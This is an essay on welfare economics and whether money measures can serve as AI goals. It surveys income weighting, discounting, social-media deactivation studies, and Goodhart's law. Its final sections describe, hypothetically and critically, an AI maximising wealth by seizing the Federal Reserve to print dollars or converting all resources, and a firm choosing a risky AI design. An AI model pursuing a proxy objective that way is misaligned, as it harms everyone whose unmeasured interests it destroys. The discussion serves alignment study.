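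Sunstein thinks that adding up dollars could give the wrong answer about whether California's air pollution rules raised welfare. In 1980, residents of wealthier areas breathed 25% less nitrogen dioxide than residents of poorer ones. By 1998, the air had improved everywhere and the difference had almost disappeared. Much of the cost fell on buyers of new cars, who paid $1,000 to $2,000 for pollution-control equipment. Sunstein doesn't claim to have shown that the rules did raise welfare.

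### Should a dollar count as a dollar?

Zachary Liscow, a law professor, describes a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. The residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one, and the residents of a poor neighbourhood $500,000. If the city goes by willingness to pay, it builds a park only in the rich neighbourhood. With logarithmic weights, under which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, the park in the poor neighbourhood does more good if the rich residents' income is more than four times that of the poor residents.

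But the residents of the poor neighbourhood would prefer $1 million in cash to a park worth half as much to them. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng builds on this kind of reasoning. He is a utilitarian who thinks only happiness is valuable in itself, but in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (2016) he argues that judges and officials should value every dollar equally in each specific decision, whoever receives it, and that governments should reduce inequality through taxes and benefits.

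Like Kaplow and Shavell, Ng argues that helping the poor through specific decisions discourages work just as a tax does, because people have less reason to earn a high income if it buys less. One of his examples is a city that keeps central parking cheap so that poor people can afford it, which leaves drivers circling for an empty space.

For example, suppose that, compared with charging the full price, cheap parking is worth $60 a year to each low earner and costs each high earner $100. A person who moves from a low-paid job to a well-paid one then loses $160 a year, just as they would under a tax. The city could instead charge the full price, take $100 a year from each high earner and give $60 to each low earner. Everyone would be as well off as under cheap parking, and the reward for earning more would be the same. If the two groups are the same size, the city would have $40 left over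 for each pair of one high earner and one low earner, so it could make both groups better off by giving each person another $20.

Ng proved a general version of this result in 1984. It holds for income groups but not for every individual, because a low earner who drives to the centre every day could still lose. It also assumes that people take such policies into account when they decide how much to work. Ng expects their mistakes to cancel out. But people probably notice a tax on their payslip more than the price of parking, so cheap parking would discourage work less than an equivalent tax.

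Glick and Lozada reject the idea that equality has to make a country poorer. They point out that the American economy grew faster in the decades after the New Deal, when incomes were more equal, than after 1980. This is weak evidence, since so much else changed. Even if they are right, Ng's argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the size of the disincentive. If taxes did no harm at all, there would be even less reason to help the poor through inefficient parking.

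### When the money never arrives

Ng's argument seems right for parking fees in a country with a working tax system. But it fails for the wells if Helen lives in Canada and Samuel in Malawi, because no government taxes her to support him. If Helen paid $900 for the rig and Samuel received the money, he would be much better off than with a well, for which he would pay only $100. If she gets the rig and he gets nothing, the choice only makes a rich person slightly better off. An AI with users all over the world would constantly face choices like this, and it would have to either arrange the payment to Samuel or give his dollars more weight.

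Ng accepts that the transfers have to happen, and he limits the rule to changes that are small for each person. He compares a project that gives $10,000 each to 100 million people with one that gives $1 trillion to a single person chosen at random. The totals are the same, but the first project is obviously better, because a person's first few thousand dollars help them more than their last few billion. This is true whether or not the winner was already rich.

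Taxes also miss needs that don't show up in a person's income. Sunstein imagines a poor, disabled woman who could work if her employer made a $150 change to the workplace, but who would pay only $20 for it. A benefit based on income would give her the same amount as an equally poor neighbour without a disability. A rule requiring such workplace changes reaches exactly the people who need them, and this may be worth some waste.

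### Children and sheep

Young children have no money, so what they need counts only if somebody else will pay for it. In *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, the economist Peter Hammond (1982) quotes Posner's view that people who can't earn enough to support themselves "are entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them. Posner conceded that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but thought no major ethical system could avoid it.

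A utilitarian counts the suffering of a person with no money as much as anyone else's. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, and such people would surely want some protection in case they couldn't earn a living. Posner rejected Rawls's approach partly because it gives weight to "the claims of the nonproductive".

Most parents spend a great deal on their children, so in practice the market reflects many children's interests. But Hammond asks what happens to a child whose parents are callous and greedy. Under a measure based on willingness to pay, the neglect of that child counts as a loss only if other people would pay to prevent it. Governments pay for schools and forbid child labour regardless of what parents would pay for.

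Animals are in an even weaker position. Posner wrote that they count "only insofar as they enhance wealth", so that the right number of sheep is the number at which one more would cost as much to keep as it brings in. Suppose keeping a hen outside a cage costs a farmer $4 more a year, and shoppers would pay $3 extra for her eggs. By Posner's measure the hen should stay in the cage, however bad that is for her, because what she feels makes no difference unless a human being cares about it. If shoppers would pay $5 extra, she should come out.

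Ng, who has written about animal suffering since the 1990s, objects to this and suggests that we could reasonably regard a wild animal's habitat as its wealth. But a badger can't name the price at which it would sell its habitat. A person would have to name it for the badger, and would need some view of how much the badger's life matters. Similarly, an AI that counts animal suffering as an externality can put a number on the suffering, but it has to derive that number from biology and ethics because animals don't buy anything.

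### What a dollar is worth in a hundred years

People who haven't been born can't bid either, and cost-benefit analysis further reduces the weight of their losses by discounting them. At a rate *r*, a dollar of damage *t* years from now counts as 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars today. Damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as $138,000 at 2% a year, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%. The Office of Management and Budget used 3% and 7% in its 2003 instructions and 2% in the version that Trump revoked.

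The English philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out the standard formula for the rate in 1928:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the same exponent as in the income weights. Their product reflects the assumption that future people will be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. The other term, δ (delta), is a discount for time alone, which applies even if future people are no richer than we are.

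A famous dispute about climate change was largely over these numbers. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of 2% gives 5.5%, close to what investors earn in markets. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

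A large δ is hard to justify ethically. At 1.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 20 deaths 200 years from now, purely because of the date. Stern chose 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity won't be around. The term ηg is easier to defend, but anyone who counts a dollar for less because its owner will be rich in 2126 should also count Helen's dollar for less than Samuel's today. People who oppose income weights tend to overlook this.

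Nordhaus had a different reason for using a market rate. If $4,700 invested today would grow to $1 million in a century, it is wasteful to spend $10,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage then, because investing the $10,000 would leave our descendants more than enough to make up for the harm. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody has to set the money aside, and every government for a hundred years has to leave it alone. Otherwise the descendants are in the same position as Samuel, who could have been compensated but wasn't. Market interest rates also come from deals between people alive now, so they reflect the return living savers want for waiting, not how much weight those savers ought to give to people who come later.

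### Whose wishes would an obedient AI serve?

An AI that did what its users asked would have many of the same gaps, even if nobody gave it a monetary goal. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that solving the technical problem of making AI follow people's intentions would mostly multiply the wealth of the people alive at the time, and that they would spend it as people do now, mainly on themselves, their families and their friends. In the American household budget he cites, only 3.1% went to gifts and charity.

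Barnett doesn't expect the market to correct this. People who hire a worker want the work done for them, not for humanity in general, and Barnett thinks they will choose AI systems the same way. He also doesn't expect people to act on their moral concerns when doing so is expensive. Many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but still eat meat. He considers it at least somewhat likely that AI systems that can suffer would be more productive or cheaper to train, which would give their owners a reason to tolerate the suffering.

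The figure of 3.1% understates how much people do for others. It leaves out taxes, which people vote for to some extent and which pay for schools, pensions and foreign aid. It also counts spending on one's own children as selfish, although that is the main way people provide for the next generation.

A deeper objection is that people may run out of things to want for themselves. Suppose a woman benefits less from each extra dollar she spends on herself, but cares as much about the millionth stranger she helps as about the first. Once she is rich enough, she will give away every further dollar. If people were generally like this and AI made them vastly richer, they would spend most of their resources on others.

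So far, people haven't behaved this way. Charitable giving in the US stayed at about 2% of GDP over a half-century in which real income per American more than doubled. Barnett makes a similar point about how much richer we are than our ancestors. This is decent evidence about what happens when incomes double, but weak evidence about a thousandfold rise, which nobody has experienced.

A small share might also be enough. If meat grown without animals becomes cheaper than meat from farms, people can spare the animals without giving anything up, and 2% of an enormous income would pay for a lot of the help that strangers need. Barnett agrees that the conflict between consumption and suffering might disappear, and warns only against counting on it. The outcome will depend largely on costs, since the hen gets out of her cage when the extra cost falls from $4 to $3, even if people care about her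 no more than before.

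## Whether people gain from what they pay for

Any measure based on willingness to pay, with or without income weights, assumes that people benefit from what they buy. Suppose a woman pays $40 for a bottle of pills because she believes they will prevent her migraines. Total surplus counts the pills as worth at least $40 to her, even if they contain only chalk.

Philosophers disagree about why people's preferences should matter. On one view, getting what you want is what makes your life go well, not just a sign that it is going well. Defenders of this view usually mean what people would want if they knew the facts, so wanting the chalk pills doesn't count. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports this view.

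In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the view that people are better off whenever they get what they prefer. People sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false. They also want things for other people's sake. If a man sends $500 to earthquake victims in a country he will never visit, he gets what he wanted, but his own life may be no better for it, however well informed he is. An AI that added his $500 to the victims' gains could be counting the same good twice.

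Hausman and McPherson think preferences are fallible evidence of what benefits people. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, adds that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are poor evidence. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that treating preferences as evidence doesn't yet justify welfare economics, because somebody still has to show that they are reliable enough. That requires comparing people's choices with another sign of how they are doing, such as their mood or later regrets.

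Preferences are probably reliable for goods like bread and shoes, which people buy often and can soon judge. They are less reliable when people misjudge themselves or are addicted. In 2006 Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that American gym members on a monthly contract paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. In 2005 Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that higher cigarette taxes made people who were likely to smoke happier, which is hard to explain if each packet was worth its price to them.

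Sellers can also create the wants they satisfy, as Knight pointed out, but that doesn't always lead to bad purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on an online retailer that used AI to increase sales. Shoppers returned 3.9% fewer orders when AI improved the product descriptions and 11.4% fewer when it improved the marketing messages. People keep many things they regret buying, so returns are an imperfect check, but there was no sign that the AI had misled shoppers.

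### What people want for giving up Facebook

Social media is a good test because researchers have measured its value to users in several ways. Brynjolfsson and other economists have proposed GDP-B (B for benefits), a supplement to GDP that adds the consumer surplus from free and new goods. They estimate that including Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017.

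Economists estimate the surplus from a free good by asking how much money people would accept to go without it. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) reports that the median user needed about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Participants received the money only if they stayed off Facebook, so they had a reason to answer honestly. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because their budget doesn't limit what they can ask for. But $48 a month is a lot for a free website, and the usual interpretation is that Facebook makes its users much better off.

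### How they feel without it

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% earned $150 for staying away for six weeks. The rest earned $25 for staying away for only the first week, so everyone went through the process of leaving. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

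People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who left for one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which missed the study's threshold for significance after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small compared with the average improvement of 0.27 that Allcott and colleagues cite for psychological interventions. But the Facebook effect isn't far below the 0.08 that Killingsworth found for a doubling of income, so it may be worth more than it seems.

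The $25 a week limit is more than twice the $48 a month that the median user wanted, so the participants weren't just people who hardly cared about Facebook. But the experiment left out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week, and a heated election may have made social media unusually stressful. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with other apps rather than with time with friends. Michigan Public's *A short social media detox improves mental health, a study shows* (2025) mentions a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, in which limiting social media was also associated with a significant gain in well-being.

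### Paying for everyone to leave

Both experiments concern people who leave while their friends stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, wanted to know how American college students would feel if everyone left together. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who made three kinds of choice about a four-week break:

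- To leave alone, they wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
- To leave when the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave for pay, they wanted $39 and $37.
- To have all participating students leave, including themselves, they would have *paid* an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

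A student may want $55 to give up TikTok and still be willing to pay to get rid of it for everyone, because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and plans that friends share there. Economists normally rule this out by assuming that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off. Leaving alone would make that user another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. That is fairly close to the average of $65 that non-users said they would have paid for everyone else to leave.

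| Average TikTok user, compared with a campus without TikTok | Others use it | Others have left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses TikTok | −$24 | About +$39 |
| Doesn't use TikTok | −$79 | $0 |

The figure of $39 is approximate because some other students would still have been using TikTok. The average student does better by using TikTok whatever the others do, but is worse off if everybody uses it than if nobody does. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Agreeing to leave together wouldn't be enough to escape it, because each student would then be tempted to go back.

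A company can exploit such a trap. If TikTok added a feature that made being left out $10 more painful, users would ask for $65 instead of $55 to quit while others stayed. The standard measure of surplus would rise by $10 per user, but nobody would be better off.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a possible deactivation, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The mass deactivation never happened, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram survey had thought it about 45% likely that enough would. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% would pay for a month's break on campus. Some may have wanted a shared break from TikTok without wanting to abolish it.

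General dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain the results. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, users wanted a large payment to accept everyone losing the apps. Their 2026 paper, *Product market traps in social media*, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. The exact average of −$24 is doubtful, but there is good evidence that many students use a product they would rather nobody had.

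A law that removed everyone at once would be a better test. Australia has barred under-16s from the main platforms since December 2025, but a study of 408 adolescents, reported in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using them three months later. Even an effective ban on one app might only move the trap to another. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if only they did.

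### Why the three results don't conflict

A trap explains how people can want $55 to leave TikTok while others stay, yet pay for everybody to leave. It doesn't explain why people who left Facebook while others stayed felt slightly better, since in the table above a person who leaves alone loses $55.

Habit may be part of the answer. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid a different group of people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and several weeks after the experiment they still used Facebook over 20% less than a comparison group did. Some had apparently expected to miss it more than they did.

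But people care about more than their mood. In the same experiment, those who left knew less about the news. Someone might reasonably want $48 to lose touch with politics and distant relatives for a month, even if the month would be a little calmer. The mood results therefore show that the $48 doesn't measure happiness, but they don't prove that it is a mistake.

People who think welfare consists of satisfied preferences can accept the TikTok result too. Most of the TikTok users preferred that their whole campus take a break from it, but they can't buy that. A purchase, or a refusal to sell, shows only that a person would rather have the thing than go without it *while everyone else behaves as they do now*. Even if people are perfectly informed and know what is good for them, their purchases don't show that they are glad the product exists.

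### Two lawyers and two suits

The same thing happens with what economists call positional goods, which people buy in order to rank above others. Suppose Rosa and Tom are competing for a promotion worth $10,000, and each has an even chance of getting it. A $1,000 suit would raise the chance of whoever was better dressed to 70%, but if both wear one, the chances are even again. Their expected gains, after paying for any suits, are:

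| | Tom buys no suit | Tom buys a suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa buys no suit | $5,000 each | Rosa $3,000, Tom $6,000 |
| Rosa buys a suit | Rosa $6,000, Tom $3,000 | $4,000 each |

Rosa gains $1,000 by buying a suit whether or not Tom buys one, and the same is true for Tom. So they both buy one, and each ends up $1,000 poorer than if neither had. Yet each would have paid up to $2,000 for the suit, so the usual calculation gives each a consumer surplus of $1,000. This counts as a total gain of $2,000, although together they have lost $2,000.

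A defender of corrected prices can treat this as an externality. Each suit costs the other lawyer $2,000 in lost chances, and with any tax above $1,000, neither would buy one. But it is hard to know how much of a purchase is positional. Rosa's suit also keeps her warm, and a student may learn something useful from a university degree as well as impress employers with it.

In a 2023 version of their paper, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American consumers about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of the people who had bought such goods for themselves, 44% would have preferred a world without the brands, as would 69% of people who didn't own any. The questions were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by disapproving of luxury, but their answers suggest that traps aren't confined to social media.

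### How to read the chatbot figures

Estimates of the consumer surplus from AI chatbots use nearly the same method as the Facebook study, except that nobody has to give anything up. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an early US estimate of $97 billion for 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at $116 billion in July 2025. Their latest figure is $183 billion, and until March 2026 most of the growth came from users asking for more money to give up chatbots.

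Respondents considered giving up chatbots while others kept using them, so the totals correspond to the $55 for TikTok, not the −$24. This matters more if one person's use makes life worse for people who don't use chatbots. A man who asks a chatbot why his bread didn't rise does his neighbour no harm, but if he uses it to polish a job application, other applicants may have to do the same to keep up, as with the suits. About 49% of the users in the March survey used chatbots for work, so some of the money they asked for may reflect a fear of falling behind.

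Chatbots probably resemble maps more than TikTok. The most common uses in the March survey were finding information, practical guidance and writing, and few of these depend on what the user's friends are doing. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses internet browsing records, also suggests that households that adopt ChatGPT finish productive tasks online faster and gain leisure time. A negative true surplus would therefore be surprising, but the surplus could still be well below $183 billion, since even the value of maps fell significantly when the experiment had everyone give them up.

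Effects on well-being are a separate concern. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those whose access to AI assistants was blocked with a browser extension became less lonely and had more contact with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of companion chatbots and found that heavier use was associated with lower well-being, apparently because heavy users saw fewer people in person. That study can't rule out that unhappy people turn to chatbots, but the experiment avoids this problem because participants were assigned at random.

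A chatbot user may ask for $100 a month to give up the service because it saves ten hours of work, or because it has become a substitute for company, and the measured surplus is $100 in both cases. The difference matters most for heavy users. The median valuation among regular users was about $37 a month higher than among infrequent ones. Regular users may benefit most, or they may find it hardest to stop. Researchers could learn more by paying users to stop for a month, then asking how much they would want to stop for a second. If the amount dropped sharply, habit would explain much of the original figure.

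### Who else would judge better?

The best reason to trust people's purchases despite all this is that anyone who overrules their choices may do worse. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that when the public interferes with a person's private conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. People know things about their own lives that outsiders don't, and they suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Waldfogel's survey of presents suggested that even friends and relatives often guess badly what a person would buy.

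Outsiders also tend to assume the worst about people they don't know well. Many officials and donors have worried that poor people would waste cash on alcohol and tobacco. In 2017 David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed 19 studies of cash transfer programmes and found that, on average, recipients spent slightly less on these things than before. Replacing the cash with food parcels to protect recipients from such spending would therefore have been unnecessary.

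An AI might know a person's habits better than any official or relative does, and it could be right more often, but it would also be harder to correct. Suppose an AI treats a user's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, and disregards any it judges to be uninformed, addictive or manufactured. If the user objects, the AI can dismiss the objection on the same grounds. An AI with a mistaken idea of what is good for people would then have no way to discover the mistake, and a company that controlled the AI could use the same reasoning to steer people towards whatever the company preferred.

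This is a strong argument against letting an AI replace people's choices with its own theory of their welfare. It is a much weaker defence of prices, because the best evidence against social media comes from users' own choices. The students who would pay to have TikTok removed weren't deferring to an expert, and neither were the roughly 2,000 Americans in a study published in 2022 by Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song. Some of those Americans received a tool for limiting their own future screen time. They used it, and their time on social media and similar apps fell by about 16%.

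An AI could therefore give people more ways to express what they want without deciding for them. It could offer to block an app for a month and ask afterwards whether they missed it. It could tell Rosa and Tom that both would gain from agreeing to wear their old suits. Such help respects people's judgment at least as much as a shop does, and it uses information that a purchase can't provide.

Helping everyone to leave TikTok at once is harder to justify in this way. Although 60% of its users would have paid for that, some of the other 40% presumably enjoy TikTok and don't feel trapped. A campus vote could decide this, but it would overrule the minority on how they spend their own evenings. An AI that only added up the dollars would find that TikTok causes a loss of $24 per user and shut it down without asking any of them.

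## Why a goal measured in money fails when an AI pursues it hard

An AI that tries to increase wealth, rather than just measure it, changes the world in ways that can break the link between money and the things people want. Readers of the blog *Overcoming Bias* argued about this in August 2008, in the comments on a post about happiness.

In the post *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then make more intelligent machines value what the simple ones had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky replied that this would seem to work while the machine was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. A much more capable machine, he argued, could make smiles without involving people at all, for instance as tiny molecular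 pictures of smiling faces.

Tim Tyler, who runs the website Lotus Artificial Life, thought the first AIs would more likely maximise the worth of the companies that made them. "A utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous," Tyler wrote. (A utility function here means an objective function.) One reader replied with a link to an article on hyperinflation. Tyler suggested measuring wealth in gold, silver or barrels of oil instead. He added that wealth is easier to measure than happiness and harder to counterfeit.

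A reader then described how an AI could exploit such definitions. If its goal is dollars, it could get more by seizing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and issuing 3^^^3 of them than it could earn from any business. (This number is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.) If its goal is barrels of oil, it could open an oil bank and issue far more vouchers than it has barrels. Any single voucher would still buy a barrel, so the AI would look immensely rich if it multiplied the price of one voucher by the number of vouchers. People value the gold in Fort Knox the same way, although selling it all would make the price collapse.

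Tyler replied that nobody would accept the vouchers, that the AI would know this, and that the goal was real access to resources, not a large number in a register. This is a fair answer to the printed dollars and the vouchers, since designers can define wealth better than as "dollars". But an AI that controls all the world's iron and energy has plenty of access to resources, even if people have none. Another reader pointed out that an AI with a goal measured in resources would cut down every tree for lumber and turn every animal into oil, even if technology no longer needed lumber or oil.

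Tyler also argued that the measure needn't be precise, because nobody would mind ending up with slightly too much gold if they were still a billionaire. That is true of a billionaire, because buying gold leaves the rest of the world as it was. The billionaire still has air, food and friends, even though the measure leaves them out. An AI that could turn almost anything into gold would turn these into gold too, so an error that hardly affects a billionaire could do great harm to everyone else.

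Tyler conceded much of this in *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay that grew out of the exchange. A superintelligence that aimed to create wealth might take over the World Bank and print dollars, or strip-mine the planet for gold until gold was worth little. Measuring wealth by the value of a broad portfolio of goods might limit the damage, but Tyler thought it would be extremely hard to make the portfolio complete.

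### Would an AI that could correct wealth still need it?

The reader who mentioned the lumber also made a more general argument. Suppose somebody finds a way to value every resource, and the AI turns the resources into products and distributes them as people wish. One of the products will cause cancer, because nobody told the AI that people want to avoid it. To avoid every such mistake, the AI would have to know what people want at least as well as they do. The reader concluded that "we can ignore wealth" in that case and ask the AI to do what it knows we want.

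A plan's value to people equals the wealth it creates plus the value, positive or negative, of everything that wealth leaves out. An AI that can calculate both parts for any plan can aim directly at the total, so mentioning wealth in its goal adds nothing.

This argument is convincing about the goal, but prices are still useful, because a correction can be much easier to estimate than the total. The town that subsidised flu jabs, for example, only had to estimate the benefit to other people. Prices are redundant only for an AI that already knows everything people want, and Hayek gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could know that.

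The town needed only one correction because it changed only one thing in the economy. An AI that reorganised the whole economy would need a correction for everything it changed, and the list of corrections would amount to a full account of what people want. So the redundancy argument is weak against a modest use of corrected prices but strong against an AI that maximises wealth.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted in the same thread that a sufficiently intelligent machine with wide experience would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He was largely right. Today's language models can explain why a person who asks for more dollars doesn't want hyperinflation. This makes money less attractive as a goal, because much of its appeal was that a program could count dollars when it couldn't handle anything subtler. But Legg also warned that a machine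 with a good model of human ethics won't necessarily adopt it as a goal. An AI whose objective is dollars could print them even if it predicted that its designers would be horrified.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it to control something. If a central bank limits one kind of bank deposit because its growth has accompanied inflation, banks and their customers switch to other kinds, and the old pattern disappears. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

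In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and all of them apply to money:

- **Choosing the highest score also selects for error.** Suppose an AI funds whichever of a thousand projects has the highest estimated profit. If half of the variation in the estimates is error, the winner will on average be only half as far above the typical project as it looks.
- **A pattern can break down at extremes.** People in richer countries tend to live longer, but no country has yet devoted everything it has to producing dollars.
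- **Raising the measure may not raise what it measures.** Companies with good products tend to have high share prices, but a company can also raise its share price by buying back its own shares, which does nothing for the products.
- **Other people respond.** If an AI lends to the firms that report the highest profits, more firms will exaggerate their profits.

Errors in the estimates are the least worrying of these problems, because they usually only make the gains smaller than expected. A pattern that breaks down at extremes is more serious, because pursuing the measure further can make people worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

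### What happens to the things the goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a goal fails if an AI pursues it hard. They begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. In their model, people care about several features of the world and always want more of each, but resources are limited. A designer gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these features, and the robot keeps improving the world according to that goal for as long as it can.

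Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal is at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, so it would not have settled yet.

An imaginary island with 100 units of resources shows the harm this can do. People use *x* units for goods with a price and *y* units for things without one, such as clean rivers. The true value to them is ln *x* + ln *y*, so doubling either always adds the same amount. At first *x* and *y* are both 10, and the other 80 units are idle. The islanders then tell an AI to increase *x*.

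| Priced goods (*x*) | Unpriced things (*y*) | Idle resources | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 6.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.8 (the best possible) |

Until *x* reaches 90, everything the AI does makes the islanders better off, and anyone who tested it would conclude that *x* was an excellent goal. After that, the AI can increase *x* only by taking resources from *y*. Going from 90 to 99 raises *x* by a tenth but cuts *y* by nine tenths. The islanders then have almost ten times as many priced goods as at the start but are slightly worse off. If the AI continues, the true value falls without limit.

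Giving *y* a shadow price doesn't solve the problem if the price stays fixed. When *x* is 90 and *y* is 10, one more unit of *y* is worth nine units of *x*. But an AI told to maximise *x* + 9*y* would move everything into *y*, and at 99 units of *y* and one of *x*, the true value would be back at 4.6. The right shadow price falls from nine to one on the way to the best split. The prices of traded goods adjust like this as people buy and sell, but the shadow price of a clean river changes only when somebody re-estimates it.

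Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited losses. For every level of value, the possible states of the world that reach it must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that people can't make up for an ever greater loss of one thing with an ever greater gain in another. If the condition holds and a feature missing from the goal can fall far enough, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually pushes the true value below any given level. If it doesn't hold, some incomplete goals avoid this. For example, on an island where people cared only about the sum *x* + *y*, the AI could turn rivers into priced goods without making anyone worse off.

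Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site begins with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a true value of 16. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement, the true value could rise to 20 at first, when all four are at 5. But the site would end up with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two, a true value of about 14.1. They found that the true value eventually fell whichever two features they put in the goal.

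The theorems don't predict what any particular AI will do. They assume a robot that never stops and a world in which everything competes for the same resources. In practice, things without a price often help produce things that have one. For example, a company that wants its staff to work well has a reason to let them sleep. But a profit-seeker would protect their sleep only to the extent that it was profitable, and would stop protecting it once machines could do the work.

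Companies have pursued profit for centuries without reducing everything else to a minimum, because customers leave, courts intervene and employees refuse to do things they find disgraceful. A restaurant owner who tells the manager to raise profits doesn't have to add that the manager mustn't serve leftovers from other tables. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) relates AI to what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different goals. Agency costs are the resulting losses plus the cost of supervising the agent. These costs could be much higher with an AI that follows its goal literally than with the restaurant manager, because the owner would have to think of forbidding leftovers in advance.

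### Share prices and the end of money

A company's share price also falls short as a goal. The economist James Miller's 2012 paper *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity* considers a company whose AI might make it trillions of dollars but might also destroy the value of money. Money would lose its value if the AI killed everyone or redistributed all wealth regardless of who had owned what.

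Suppose the company can choose between two designs. A safe one will certainly be worth $150 billion. A risky one will be worth $200 billion if it works, but has a 30% chance of killing everyone. Investors choosing between shares and cash can ignore the outcome in which everyone dies, because their cash would be worthless then too. They therefore compare $200 billion with $150 billion, and a company that maximises its share price picks the risky design. An investor who instead treated extinction as losing only the investment would value the risky design at 70% of $200 billion, or $140 billion, and prefer the safe one.

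Investors also have no reason to pay for very good outcomes in which money no longer matters. Miller concluded that such a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for keeping AI friendly. Small shareholders wouldn't prevent this, because none could expect to affect the outcome.

Robin Hanson, whose response appeared with Miller's chapter, accepted the reasoning but thought the assumptions extreme. Miller imagines that one publicly traded company develops a complete AI in one go and remakes the world overnight, before anyone can react. Hanson also thought private companies were more likely to attempt such a project. In the United States they made 54.5% of business investment in 2007, and a controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of them. Such an owner would probably think about outcomes in which money becomes worthless.

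Hanson is right that the size of the problem depends on how much one company can affect the outcome. But the reasoning about shares and cash holds whenever a disaster would make the investors' other assets worthless too, even if many companies are involved and the change is gradual. His point about private owners also gives little reassurance about an AI whose only goal is to maximise a share price, because an owner also wants to stay alive and probably has children.

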